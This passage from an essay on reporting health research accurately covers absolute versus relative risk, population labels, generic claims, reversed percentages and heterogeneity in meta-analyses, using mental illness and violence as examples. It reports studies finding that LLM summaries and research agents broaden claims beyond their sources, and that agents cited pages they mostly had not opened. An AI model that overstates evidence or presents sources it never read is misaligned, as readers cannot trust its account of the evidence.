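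*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. Specialists in the study named the "absence of errors and omissions" as a sign that a summary was AI-written. But they were judging summaries for clinicians, which have more space for results than a post does.

### How readers judge relative and absolute risks

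Relative numbers make effects seem larger, even to doctors. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 94% of doctors agreed that a drug was effective when they saw the relative reduction in deaths, but only 68% agreed when they saw the same result as a reduction of 2 percentage points. In another study, 57% of patients would choose a medicine when its benefit was described in relative terms, and 15% would choose it when the benefit was described in absolute terms. Only 28% of those patients could work out the absolute benefit from the baseline risk and the relative change, so it is safer to give the absolute risks with and without the treatment.

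In March 2019, Farmer and colleagues ran their own test in a live BBC News story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, rather than asking about hypothetical choices. Some readers were told that eating more than two portions a week lowered the chances of impairment by 50%. Others were told that about 9 in 100 people who ate that much had a diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 who ate less than one portion. A survey at the end of the story drew 1,093 usable responses.

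The researchers asked 189 people who had read only "50%" to estimate the two absolute risks. Their median guesses, 9 and 17 in 100, were close to the truth, but individual guesses varied widely and were typically off by 6 points for the lower risk and 11 for the higher one. People who had read the absolute numbers typically remembered both exactly. This difference is unsurprising, since one group was guessing and the other was remembering, but readers of a post that gives only a relative risk have to guess.

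Readers may do worse on a less familiar subject. Many people know roughly how common memory problems are in old age, but few would know how many young adults with depression commit an assault in a year. Someone who guesses 40 in 100 would take "50% higher risk" to mean 60 in 100, which is ten times the figure in the sleep study.

### Do numbers drive readers away?

A common objection to including numbers is that lay readers dislike or misunderstand them. Family doctors gave both reasons in *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, a study of software that estimates a patient's chance of having cancer. One said patients "get very hung up on numbers". Some of their colleagues thought patients had a right to know their risk.

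The BBC experiment found no sign that absolute numbers put people off. Readers of the two versions rated the story about equally interesting and equally easy to understand. However, four in five participants had a degree. All of them had also reached the end of the story and agreed to a survey, so the experiment couldn't detect readers who saw a number and left.

Data from social media fill part of that gap, though they concern climate science rather than health. *Numeric social-media posts engage people with climate science* (Peters, Markowitz and colleagues, 2024) analysed eight million tweets by climate scientists. Tweets with a numeral got 16.9% more retweets but 5.2% fewer likes. On a Reddit climate forum, posts with numerals got 31.7% more upvotes. These are correlations, and a date such as "2020" counted as a numeral. The abstract claims that numerals "increased sharing up to 31.7%",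 which presents a correlation as a cause, gives no baseline and describes upvotes as sharing.

The same researchers also ran an experiment in which 212 people read tweets that described the consequences of climate change with or without exact figures. When tweets included exact figures, 20.5% of participants were at least somewhat likely to share them, compared with about 17% for the other versions. Participants also trusted these tweets more and found them clearer. The benefit was smaller for people less comfortable with numbers, the readers the objection is mostly about.

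## Wrong population labels

A population label is the wording a post uses for who or what the researchers studied. A post can report a study's numbers correctly but get this label wrong in three ways. In substitution, the post names a different group, such as children when the study was of students. In broadening, it applies the result to a larger group than the one studied. In reversal, it swaps the two groups in a percentage, so the share of violent offenders with a diagnosis becomes the share of people with that diagnosis who are violent.

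A careless writer could make all three errors with the invented sleep study:

| Error | Accurate | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution | Outpatients with depression aged 18 to 25 who slept poorly reported more assaults. | Teenagers who slept poorly reported more assaults. |
| Broadening | Outpatients with depression aged 18 to 25 who slept poorly reported more assaults. | People who sleep poorly commit more assaults. |
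| Reversal | Of the patients who reported an assault, 60% slept poorly. | Of the patients who slept poorly, 60% reported an assault. |

### Students, children and mice

In May 2025 the US government's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, chaired by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies the report cited did not appear to exist. Those studies got most of the attention, but the commission had also misdescribed real research. Techdirt mentioned this later in the headline of *RFK Jr.’s MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Seem To Exist* (2025).

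Mariana Figueiro, whose work the commission cited on children's sleep, told NOTUS that her team had studied college students and that the citation named the wrong journal. Joanne McKenzie, a biostatistician, had worked on a review that the commission cited as evidence for psychotherapy over medication. She told NOTUS that the review didn't cover psychotherapy and only compared newer antidepressants with each other and with a placebo. The commission substituted one population for another in Figueiro's case, but its error in McKenzie's case was about the treatments.

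AI's role is less clear. The Washington Post found that some links in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. This is strong evidence that someone used an OpenAI tool to find or format some of the references, but it doesn't establish that a chatbot wrote the text or mislabeled the students as children. A person in a hurry could also have made that mistake. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and the government posted a corrected version.

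Writers can also make an animal study look like a human one by not mentioning the animals, because readers assume that medical findings are about people. In 2019 the researcher James Heathers started a Twitter account, @justsaysinmice, to point out headlines that did this. Triunfol and Gouveia (2021), in *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?*, counted how often this happens in Alzheimer's research. Mice don't get Alzheimer's naturally, so researchers alter their genes or damage their brains to imitate parts of it. Nearly all the Alzheimer's drugs tested in animals have later failed in patients.

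Of 623 mouse studies from 2018 and 2019, 218 (35%) didn't mention mice in their titles. Of 1,535 news headlines, 1,067 (69.5%) didn't mention mice. Headlines mentioned mice or used another word for animals 46.2% of the time when the paper's title mentioned mice, and 10.4% of the time when it didn't.

Most of that gap came from one website, ALZFORUM, which lists papers under their original titles. After the researchers removed headlines that copied the title word for word, the figures were 19.9% and 13.6%. People who wrote new headlines left the animals out about 83% of the time, and a clear title seems to have helped only a little.

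The papers that didn't mention mice in the title also got about twice as many tweets, an average of 18.8 against 9.7. Omitting the mice may have made them more appealing, but a few very popular papers can raise an average a lot, and researchers may choose broader titles for their more striking results. Triunfol worked for Humane Society International, which campaigns against animal testing, though a count of words in titles leaves little room for bias. Only 8 of the 156 journals that the researchers checked required authors to name the species in the title, and 11 papers in those journals left it out anyway.

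*Clinical impact of high-profile animal-based research reported in the UK national press* found that British newspapers often overstated what animal results meant for human health, but also cites evidence that more articles now make clear that the research was on animals.

### Do LLMs keep the population?

LLMs can also omit that a study was done on animals. For *FACTPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had three LLMs rewrite 115 abstracts in plain language. One abstract described a study testing whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama-2 left out the rats and presented the research question as a finding, writing that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones".

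Two senior medical students scored how each of the 345 summaries described the population, treatment, comparison group, outcomes and results, from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate). Population had the lowest score of the five for both GPT-4 (3.12) and Alpaca (3.30). A 3 meant the description was vague or slightly inaccurate, so the models probably described the population imprecisely more often than they invented one. Alpaca may have scored higher than GPT-4 because it mostly copied phrases from the abstract. All three models date from 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

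Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, found fewer problems, even though most of the models they used were no better. They publish a newsletter for doctors in which OpenAI models summarise new trials. One reviewer compared summaries of 96 trials with the original abstracts. With the prompt "Summarize this abstract", 91.7% of the summaries included the right patient population, but only 44.8% had the right number of participants. A longer prompt that listed the details to include raised these figures to 97.9% and 85.4%.

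The reviewer marked each detail as right or wrong, so a vague label that would have scored 3 in FACTPICO may have passed here. In a later check of 30 summaries from autumn 2025, none gave a wrong population, but with so small a sample the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. The check also didn't count summaries that left the population out. These results suggest that an LLM can usually name the patients correctly when it has room. Someone who wants a one-line post should ask for the population explicitly, because it is one of the easiest details to cut.

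### Broadening a finding without changing the noun

People often broadened findings when they tweeted them, even before AI help was common. Replacing "outpatients with depression" with "people" obviously broadens a claim, but so does switching to the present tense, as in "Outpatients with depression who sleep poorly commit more assaults."

That sentence is a generic, and generics are hard to disprove because they don't specify how many members of a group they cover. One child who hates sweets doesn't refute "children like sweets". The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie points out that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" even though very few do. People seem especially ready to accept generics about danger, so generics are risky in posts about mental illness. Someone who posts "people with psychosis are violent" can defend it with a handful of cases, while many readers will think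 it means most people with psychosis are violent.

### The test by Peters and Chin-Yee

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three markers of broadening in the way a text states its results:

- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- the present tense, as when "was associated with" becomes "is associated with"
- a recommendation, such as "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy)

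A text with at least one of these counted as generalised. Two experts coded the texts, and a third researcher, who didn't know which ones an LLM had written, independently coded 100 of them. Agreement was high, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.95.

The researchers gave ten models 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 100 from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full medical articles, though not every model received all of them. This produced 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles. They tried three prompts. One asked only for a summary, one told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

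The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts were generalised. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 were.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
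| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. Each percentage is the number of generalised summaries minus the number of generalised abstracts. With the simple prompt, this gives 26% for DeepSeek (46 − 20) and 45% for ChatGPT-4o (65 − 20). With the accuracy prompt, it gives 73% for LLaMA 3.3 (93 − 20).

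ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims in 48 of 100 abstracts and narrowed them in 3, and the reported 45% is the difference. Twenty of the abstracts were already generalised, so only 80 could be broadened. ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of those 80, so the 45% figure understates how often it broadened a claim when it could.

GPT-4 Turbo had much less left to generalise in the multidisciplinary journals. Subtracting the medical abstracts from the totals shows that 88 of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts were already generalised, compared with 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's simple-prompt summaries of them. For papers like these, a writer would need to check how broad the abstract's claims are, as well as the chatbot's draft.

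Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because the Claude models had the lowest rates and none differed significantly from the abstracts. This is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the evidence doesn't really separate from ChatGPT-4.5. Claude 3.7 produced 40 generalised summaries, twice the number of generalised abstracts and one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5. The researchers list ChatGPT-4.5 among the six models that overgeneralised because its p-value was 0.047, while Claude 3.7's was 0.064. Neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they had set for this analysis.

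The paper also describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalised conclusions, but 39 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. If 20 of 100 abstracts contain such conclusions, even a model that generalised in all 100 summaries would do so only five times as often. LLaMA 3.3's 89 generalised summaries are about four and a half times as many.

### Expert summaries, the accuracy prompt and temperature

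The researchers also compared LLMs with medical experts, who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds of generalising beyond the article were 4.85 times as high for these LLMs as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

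News reports, following the paper's abstract, describe this as "nearly five times as likely", but the ratio between the percentages is probably smaller. If 30% of the experts' summaries had been generalised, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would correspond to about 68% of the LLM summaries, a little over twice as many. The comparison also included no Claude model. The experts were writing for readers who would notice an overstatement. Press officers have more reason to promote a finding, so they might not have beaten the LLMs by as much.

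Across the models, the accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalised summary compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and improved from 31 to 24. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracy may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that the prompt didn't name the error. "The treatment is effective" isn't obviously inaccurate, so telling a model to avoid inaccuracies wouldn't necessarily make it change "is" to "was". Isch and colleagues had better results with causal claims when they asked for caution.

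Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a larger effect. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower than at 0.7. This is useful to developers, but people who use ChatGPT through its website generally can't change the setting.

As Grawitch's objection implies, the biggest limitation is that the researchers didn't test whether the broader claims were warranted. Their markers are also grammatical, so they would miss many wrong labels. "In this study, children slept worse after using screens" is in the past tense and contains no recommendation, so it would count as restricted even if the participants had been college students.

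### How "broader" became "inaccurate"

Utrecht University, where Peters works, publicised the study in an announcement titled *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. According to the announcement, LLMs "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. But the study measured how often summaries made broader claims than the texts they summarised, and a broader claim may still be true.

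The 73% also comes from one model with the prompt that gave its worst result. "Up to" makes the sentence correct, but a reader could easily conclude that chatbots get most studies wrong. The headline is itself a present-tense claim about "most leading chatbots", based on six of ten models.

The researchers share responsibility with the press office. Their paper calls overgeneralisation a subtle form of "hallucination", and Peters describes the summaries as "exaggerated" in the announcement. They also reasonably argue that someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the source claims, so any broader claim is a poor summary. The phrase "broader than the source" would have expressed this.

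A post could broaden the result further to "AI exaggerates science". Researchers often generalise in this way. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% (interval 47.3% to 57.9%) of abstracts that evaluate AI models draw a conclusion about AI in general from tests of particular models.

### What is known about newer models

Companies have since replaced all ten models with newer ones, and no one seems to have repeated the test on the models of late 2026. Williams tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 but didn't score population labels separately. The closest recent evidence is from Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They had seven AI systems write long reports from many sources. An LLM then scored each main claim from 1 to 5, according to how much stronger or broader it was than the documents the system had cited. The researchers consider a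 claim materially misleading if it scores 3 or more. These are the results for the largest of four sets of questions, leaving out two open-source systems:

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

One recurring fault was "scope expansion", in which a system turned a result from one set-up into a general conclusion. The scores cover other faults as well, such as hiding conflicting evidence, so they don't show how common scope expansion was. The scores are also rough, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the LLM's scores of 3 or more. Writing a report from many documents is a different task from summarising one abstract. But the Claude models did worse than the two from OpenAI, so the advice to prefer Claude may be out of date.

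When Singha Roy and colleagues told Luna and Sonnet 5 to match the strength and scope of their claims to the evidence, the share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 26% for Luna and from 61% to 44% for Sonnet 5. When they also supplied the full text of the cited documents, the share fell to 12% for Luna and 25% for Sonnet 5. The models had originally worked mostly from search snippets. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. A chatbot asked to find a study and write a post about it may therefore write the post without opening the paper.

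### How people and chatbots read generics

A broad sentence does more harm if readers interpret it broadly. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, laypeople and chatbots interpreted generics more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Peters and colleagues wrote each of 18 conclusions as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Each participant saw all 18 conclusions, six in each form.

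Across all groups, including the LLMs, the past tense made a conclusion seem narrower by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, and hedging made it seem narrower by 0.30. The past tense raised the conclusion's credibility by 0.05 points, while hedging lowered it by 0.14. A writer therefore seems to lose no credibility by choosing "reduced" over "reduces".

The past tense led readers to interpret findings more narrowly, but the effect was about half a point smaller for laypeople than for psychologists. Peters and colleagues therefore warn that advice to use the past tense may not stop the public from overgeneralising. Naming the sample, as in "among 2,000 young adults with depression", might work better, but the experiment didn't test it.

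The experts may have read generics narrowly because they notice broad claims and distrust them. Another plausible explanation, which fits the results less well, is that they assume everyone in their field understands a generic to have unstated limits. In that case they should have seen little difference between "reduces" and "reduced", but they saw more of a difference than laypeople did. Experts in other fields didn't rate generics significantly differently from laypeople, which suggests that knowledge of the subject matters more than an advanced degree, though those groups were small.

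The researchers also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% preferred the past tense "was", and only 6% preferred the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of 50 chats, and in one of them the stated reason was that hedging "can dilute the message". A writer who asks ChatGPT for the clearest wording may therefore get the one that people liked least. DeepSeek chose the generic in only 2 of 50 chats, so not all LLMs share this preference.

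### Offenders with a diagnosis, and diagnosed people who offend

In the sleep study, 60 of the 100 patients who reported an assault slept poorly. So 60% of the violent patients were poor sleepers, but only 6% of the poor sleepers (60 of 1,000) were violent. Both percentages refer to the same 60 people, but as shares of different groups.

Mixing up the two is a particular risk in research on mental illness and violence, because many studies start with prisoners or people with convictions and count how many have a diagnosis. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 adults, 10,000 have depression. In one year, the courts convict 500 adults of a violent crime, including 100 with depression.

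| | Convicted | Not convicted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| No depression | 400 | 89,600 | 90,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Of the 500 people convicted of a violent crime, 100 (20%) had depression. Those 100 were 1% of the 10,000 people with depression. It is therefore accurate to write that "one in five violent offenders had depression", but writing that "one in five people with depression committed a violent crime" makes people with depression look 20 times as dangerous as they were.

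Bayes' rule converts one percentage into the other:

P(convicted, given depression) = P(depression, given convicted) × P(convicted) / P(depression)

= 0.20 × 0.005 / 0.10 = 0.01

A study of offenders gives only the share of them who have depression, here 20%. The writer has to find out elsewhere how common convictions and depression are. Without those figures, the 20% doesn't show whether people with depression offend more than others. In this city they do, since 1% of them have a conviction, compared with 0.44% of other adults. But if 25,000 adults had depression instead of 10,000, the same 100 offenders would be only 0.4% of them, while the other 400 would be 0.53% of everyone else. People with depression would then be less likely than others to have a conviction, even though they would still make up 20% of offenders.

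A reversal is easy to miss when checking a draft, because the number and both groups appear in the source. The markers that Peters and Chin-Yee used wouldn't catch it either, because a reversed sentence such as "One in five people with depression committed a violent crime" is in the past tense, gives a quantity and recommends nothing. The best protection is to start the sentence with the group that the percentage is a share of: "Of 500 people convicted of a violent crime, 100 had depression."

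### Victims mistaken for perpetrators

A post can name the right group but give its members the wrong role. "A quarter of people with severe mental illness experience violence" describes victims. A chatbot asked to shorten it might write "Violence affects a quarter of people with severe mental illness" and then "1 in 4 severely mentally ill people involved in violence", which many readers would take to be about attackers.

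The figure of a quarter comes from *Crime Victimization in Adults With Severe Mental Illness*, in which Teplin, McClelland and colleagues (2005) interviewed 936 people in psychiatric treatment in Chicago and compared their answers with a national crime survey. More than a quarter had been victims of violent crime in the past year, over 11 times the rate in the general population after adjusting for demographic differences. All of the patients came from one city, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the choice of city alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

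In *Community Violence Perpetration and Victimization Among Adults With Mental Illnesses*, Desmarais, Van Dorn and colleagues (2014) combined five US studies with 4,480 participants. Over six months, 30.9% had been victims of violence and 23.9% had committed it, and those who had committed violence were much more likely to have also been victims. Swapping the two percentages would change each by only 7 points but would make perpetrators look more common than victims.

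These numbers can also easily be applied too broadly. The participants were psychiatric patients, many of them recruited through hospitals, so "a quarter of people with mental illness are violent" would apply the result to millions of people who have never needed that kind of care. The well-meant claim that "people with mental illness are more likely to be victims than perpetrators" is true of this sample, but it compares two rates within one group and doesn't show whether either is higher than in the general population. A post about the study could give each percentage its own verb: "In five US studies of psychiatric patients, 31% had been victims of violence in the past six months, and 24% had committed it."

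## Differences between people and studies left out

The 31% and 24% from the five US studies are averages, which can hide heterogeneity (real variation between people, groups or studies). A reader who sees only "poor sleepers committed 50% more assaults" may assume that this applies to everyone, and a generic such as "poor sleep leads to violence" gives the same impression. Writers can also make the opposite mistake of reporting a difference between groups that the data don't establish.

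### Men and women in the sleep study

In the invented sleep study, the average relative risk of 1.5 fits neither men (2.0) nor women (1.0). A writer who noticed this might post "Poor sleep is linked to assault, but only in men." That would also overstate the finding, because the difference between the sexes is uncertain.

The way to check is to test the difference directly. On the logarithmic scale, the men's result is 0.693 with a standard error of 0.266, and the women's is 0 with a standard error of 0.310. The difference is 0.693, and its standard error is

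√(0.266² + 0.310²) ≈ 0.409.

Dividing 0.693 by 0.409 gives 1.70, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. So if the relative risk were the same for both sexes, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 9% of the time.

The study can't show whether the risk differs between men and women, even though only the men's result is statistically significant. The women's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 1.84, so the data are consistent with a risk 84% higher among women who sleep poorly. An accurate post could say "All the extra assaults were among men, but the study was too small to show whether women really differ."

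Even a firm result for men would be an average. Men who slept poorly had a risk 4 percentage points higher, which could mean a small increase for every man or a large one for a few. Researchers can't tell which if they observe each person only once.

### Does social media affect every teenager differently?

Researchers can estimate effects on individuals more accurately by questioning the same people many times. For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues sent 63 Dutch pupils aged 14 and 15 six short surveys a day for a week. Each survey asked how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour. On average, they were no happier or unhappier after passive use, meaning reading or watching without posting or messaging. But 46% tended to feel better after it, 10% felt worse, and 44% showed little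 or no change.

Neither "Social media makes teenagers unhappy" nor "Social media doesn't affect teenagers" would summarize these results well. The study was also observational, so some pupils may have picked up their phones because they were already in a good mood.

The percentages are imprecise. They match 28, 6 and 27 pupils out of 61, so the "10%" who felt worse were six teenagers from one school. Sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. The researchers counted pupils as feeling better if the correlation between their use and their happiness was above 0.10, and worse if it was below -0.10. With about 35 surveys per pupil, chance would typically shift a correlation by about 0.17, more than either cutoff. The researchers estimated each pupil's correlation with a model of the whole group, which usually reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

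The researchers also found differences between pupils in only two of six analyses. One was the comparison above, and the other was of time spent viewing Instagram, where 74% of pupils showed little or no change. In their discussion, they write that most adolescents experienced no short-term change, which is true of the Instagram result but not of the earlier comparison, where the figure was 44%. A chatbot could report either finding, depending on which page of the paper someone pasted in.

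A later study by some of the same researchers, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2026), had much more negative results. It used 44,211 daily diaries, collected from 479 Dutch adolescents over 100 days, to measure well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends. Effects were consistently negative across all three measures for 60% of the adolescents, and another 13.6% had a mixture of harms and benefits. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative effects, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive effects or none.

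The choice of platforms may explain part of the gap between 10% and 60%. Every pupil in the 2020 study answered questions about WhatsApp, but none about TikTok. The questions in that study also covered the past hour, whereas those in the later study covered the whole day, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers embrace complexity in social media and teen mental health*.

The same teenagers may not stay in the same group. *Changing or stable?* compared two studies of the same adolescents and found that social media's effects on each person's mood in the two studies had a correlation of only 0.11. Noise in the individual estimates would lower this number, but even if half the variation in each set were noise, the true correlation would be only about 0.22. A post announcing that "1 in 10 teenagers is vulnerable to social media" would therefore imply that vulnerability is a lasting trait,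 which nobody has shown.

Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) object to the whole approach. In *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, they argue that researchers who describe individual users lose sight of generalising from a sample to a population. The Amsterdam group behind the 2020 study has published a reply explaining how it generalises its results. I think that study is hard to defend against this criticism, because data from 61 pupils at one school can suggest that reactions vary but provide little evidence of how many teenagers react badly.

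### How much do studies differ?

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into a weighted average. Suppose 30 research teams in 30 cities repeat the sleep study, each with slightly fewer patients. The average log odds ratio is 0.7, with a standard error of 0.1. This converts to an average odds ratio of 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.66 to 2.45.

That narrow interval describes only how precisely the teams know the average. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* points out that people sometimes mistake it for a measure of how much the effect varies. The usual model assumes that each city has its own true effect and that these effects scatter around the average with a standard deviation called tau (and a variance of tau-squared). If tau is 0.5, a typical city's odds ratio differs from the average by a factor of about 1.65 (e^0.5).

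A prediction interval estimates where the true effect in a new city would probably fall. It combines the spread between cities with the uncertainty about the average:

0.7 ± 1.96 × √(0.5² + 0.1²) ≈ −0.30 to 1.70

As odds ratios, that range is about 0.74 to 5.5. In a new city, poor sleepers' odds of assault could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter lower than other patients' to more than five times as high. In about 8% of cities, the odds ratio would be below 1, meaning poor sleepers would have lower odds than other patients. "Poor sleep doubles the odds of assault" would describe the average well, but the odds ratio in a particular city could be very different.

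This calculation treats tau as known. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* gives the standard formula, which replaces 1.96 with a larger number when there are few studies. For 30 studies that number is 2.05, which widens the interval to about 0.71 to 5.7.

Papers more often report I-squared (I²), the share of the observed variation that comes from real differences rather than chance. If all the studies are equally precise,

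I² = tau² / (tau² + v),

where v is the variance that chance adds to each study's result. In the example v is 0.05, so I² is 0.25/0.30, or 83%. Researchers often read a high I² as a wide spread of effects, a mistake that *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* warns against. The table shows why, using the same average and number of studies throughout.

| Tau | Size of each study | I² | Prediction interval for the odds ratio |
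| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | As in the example | 83% | 0.74 to 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 times larger | 98% | 0.74 to 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 50 times larger | 91% | 1.65 to 2.5 |

Making the studies larger raises I² even if the effect varies between cities as much as before. With very large studies, I² can be 91% when the effect is nearly the same everywhere, so a post that turned "I² = 91%" into "the studies wildly disagreed" could be quite wrong.

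### Schizophrenia and violence

In research on schizophrenia and violence, both people and studies differ widely. *Schizophrenia and Violence* (Fazel, Gulati and colleagues, 2009) combined 20 studies of 18,423 people with schizophrenia or another psychosis, an illness that can involve delusions or hallucinations. Of these people, 9.9% had been violent, compared with 1.6% of people in the general population samples.

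| People with psychosis, compared with the general population | Range of odds ratios | Average (95% confidence interval) | I² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 1 to 7 | 4.0 (3.0–5.3) | 88% |
| Women | 4 to 29 | 7.9 (4.0–15.4) | 86% |
| With substance abuse | 3 to 25 | 8.9 (5.4–14.7) | 93% |
| Without substance abuse | 1 to 5 | 2.1 (1.7–2.7) | 59% |

For men, the confidence interval, I² and number of studies imply a tau of about 0.5, assuming the 13 studies had similar weight. The rough prediction interval is then 1.3 to 12, far wider than the confidence interval of 3.0 to 5.3.

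The average also depends on the method. The 4.0 comes from a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies and gives small studies more influence. A fixed-effects model, which assumes a single true effect, gave 2.9. The fixed-effects model gave 2.0 for the four studies of men that allowed adjustment for socio-economic factors. Posts citing the same paper could therefore report that psychosis doubles, triples or quadruples a man's odds of violence.

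Substance abuse explains some of the variation. Five studies reported separate results for men with and without it. The odds ratio was 12.2 for men with both psychosis and substance abuse, and 2.8 for men with psychosis alone. Within each group, the studies mostly agreed (I² of 13% and 0%, respectively). Five studies are too few to be sure, but the overall average for men probably combines two quite different groups. Men with both conditions had about the same risk as men with substance abuse alone.

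Whiting, Gulati and colleagues updated the review in 2022 with 24 studies from 15 countries (*Association of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders and Violence Perpetration in Adults and Adolescents*). The average odds ratio was 4.5 for men (3.6–5.6) and 10.2 for women (7.1–14.6). The difference between the sexes was not statistically significant in 2009, but the new intervals don't overlap, so the evidence for a difference is now much stronger.

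The ratio is higher for women because women in the general population are rarely violent, so it doesn't mean that women with schizophrenia are more violent than men with it. The Hospitalist reports that in studies based on arrests or convictions, 2.3% to 24.7% of men with these disorders had a record of violence over follow-up periods of up to 35 years, compared with 0% to 5.4% of women.

The same article opens by saying that patients with schizophrenia are "4.5 times more likely" to be violent, which applies the men's odds ratio to everyone. It gives odds ratios of 9.9 with substance misuse and 3.5 without, then quotes a psychiatrist who said that the risk "declined more than sixfold" without it. The ratio fell by a factor of only 2.8. The "sixfold" may have come from subtracting 3.5 from 9.9, which gives 6.4.

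A post claiming that drugs and alcohol explain the whole link between the illness and violence would also be wrong. The average odds ratio for people without substance misuse was 2.1 in the first review and 3.5 in the update, although Fazel and colleagues cite a Swedish study that found only 1.2. The illness may also lead some people to misuse drugs, in which case substance misuse would be part of how the illness leads to violence instead of an alternative explanation.

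Reviews disagree about whether substance misuse distinguishes violent patients from others. *Systematic review of risk factors for violence in psychosis* (Lagerberg, Lambe and colleagues, 2025) combined longitudinal studies covering 203,297 people and found that those who misused substances had 2.36 times the odds of violence. Among inpatients, almost none of the risk factors it could test had a statistically significant association with violence. *Predictors of violence against others in non-affective psychosis* (Ahle, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) counted only physical violence, left out bipolar disorder and similar illnesses, and found no difference in substance use between violent and non-violent patients. It covered only 1,446 patients, so it could easily have missed a difference. A chatbot that found only one of these reviews could confidently claim in a post that substance misuse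 is linked to violence, or that it isn't, depending on which review it found.

A fair post about the 2022 review could say: "Across 24 studies, people with schizophrenia were more often violent than the general population, but the gap varied widely. The gap was larger among those who also misused alcohol or drugs. Most people with schizophrenia had no record of violence, even over decades."

### When is an average enough?

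A post can fairly give only the average if knowing about the variation wouldn't change what readers believe or do. If nearly every city had an odds ratio between 1.65 and 2.5, "about twice the odds" would be accurate enough for readers in those cities. An average is also the right number for some questions. A health service planning for next year's assaults needs to know the expected total, even if men commit all the extra ones.

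Sometimes the studies agree on the direction of an effect but not its size. *Personality disorders, violence and antisocial behaviour* gives an average odds ratio of 5.4 for violence among people with personality disorders, with results ranging from 2.4 to 17.2. All of these are above 1, so "more often violent" is a fair summary, but "5.4 times the odds" suggests more precision than the studies have. When the prediction interval includes both harm and benefit, as in the 30 cities, a post should mention that the result varied from place to place.

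In other cases researchers shouldn't calculate an average. The protocol for a review of dog bites in children, *Incidence, Prevalence, and Risk Factors of Dog Bites in Pediatric Populations*, rules out an average when there are fewer than three comparable studies, when definitions are incompatible, or when extreme variation remains unexplained. In those cases, the reviewers plan to describe the studies in words. Someone who asks a chatbot for "the overall number" from such a review is asking for a figure the reviewers deliberately left out.

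### How LLMs handle conflicting studies

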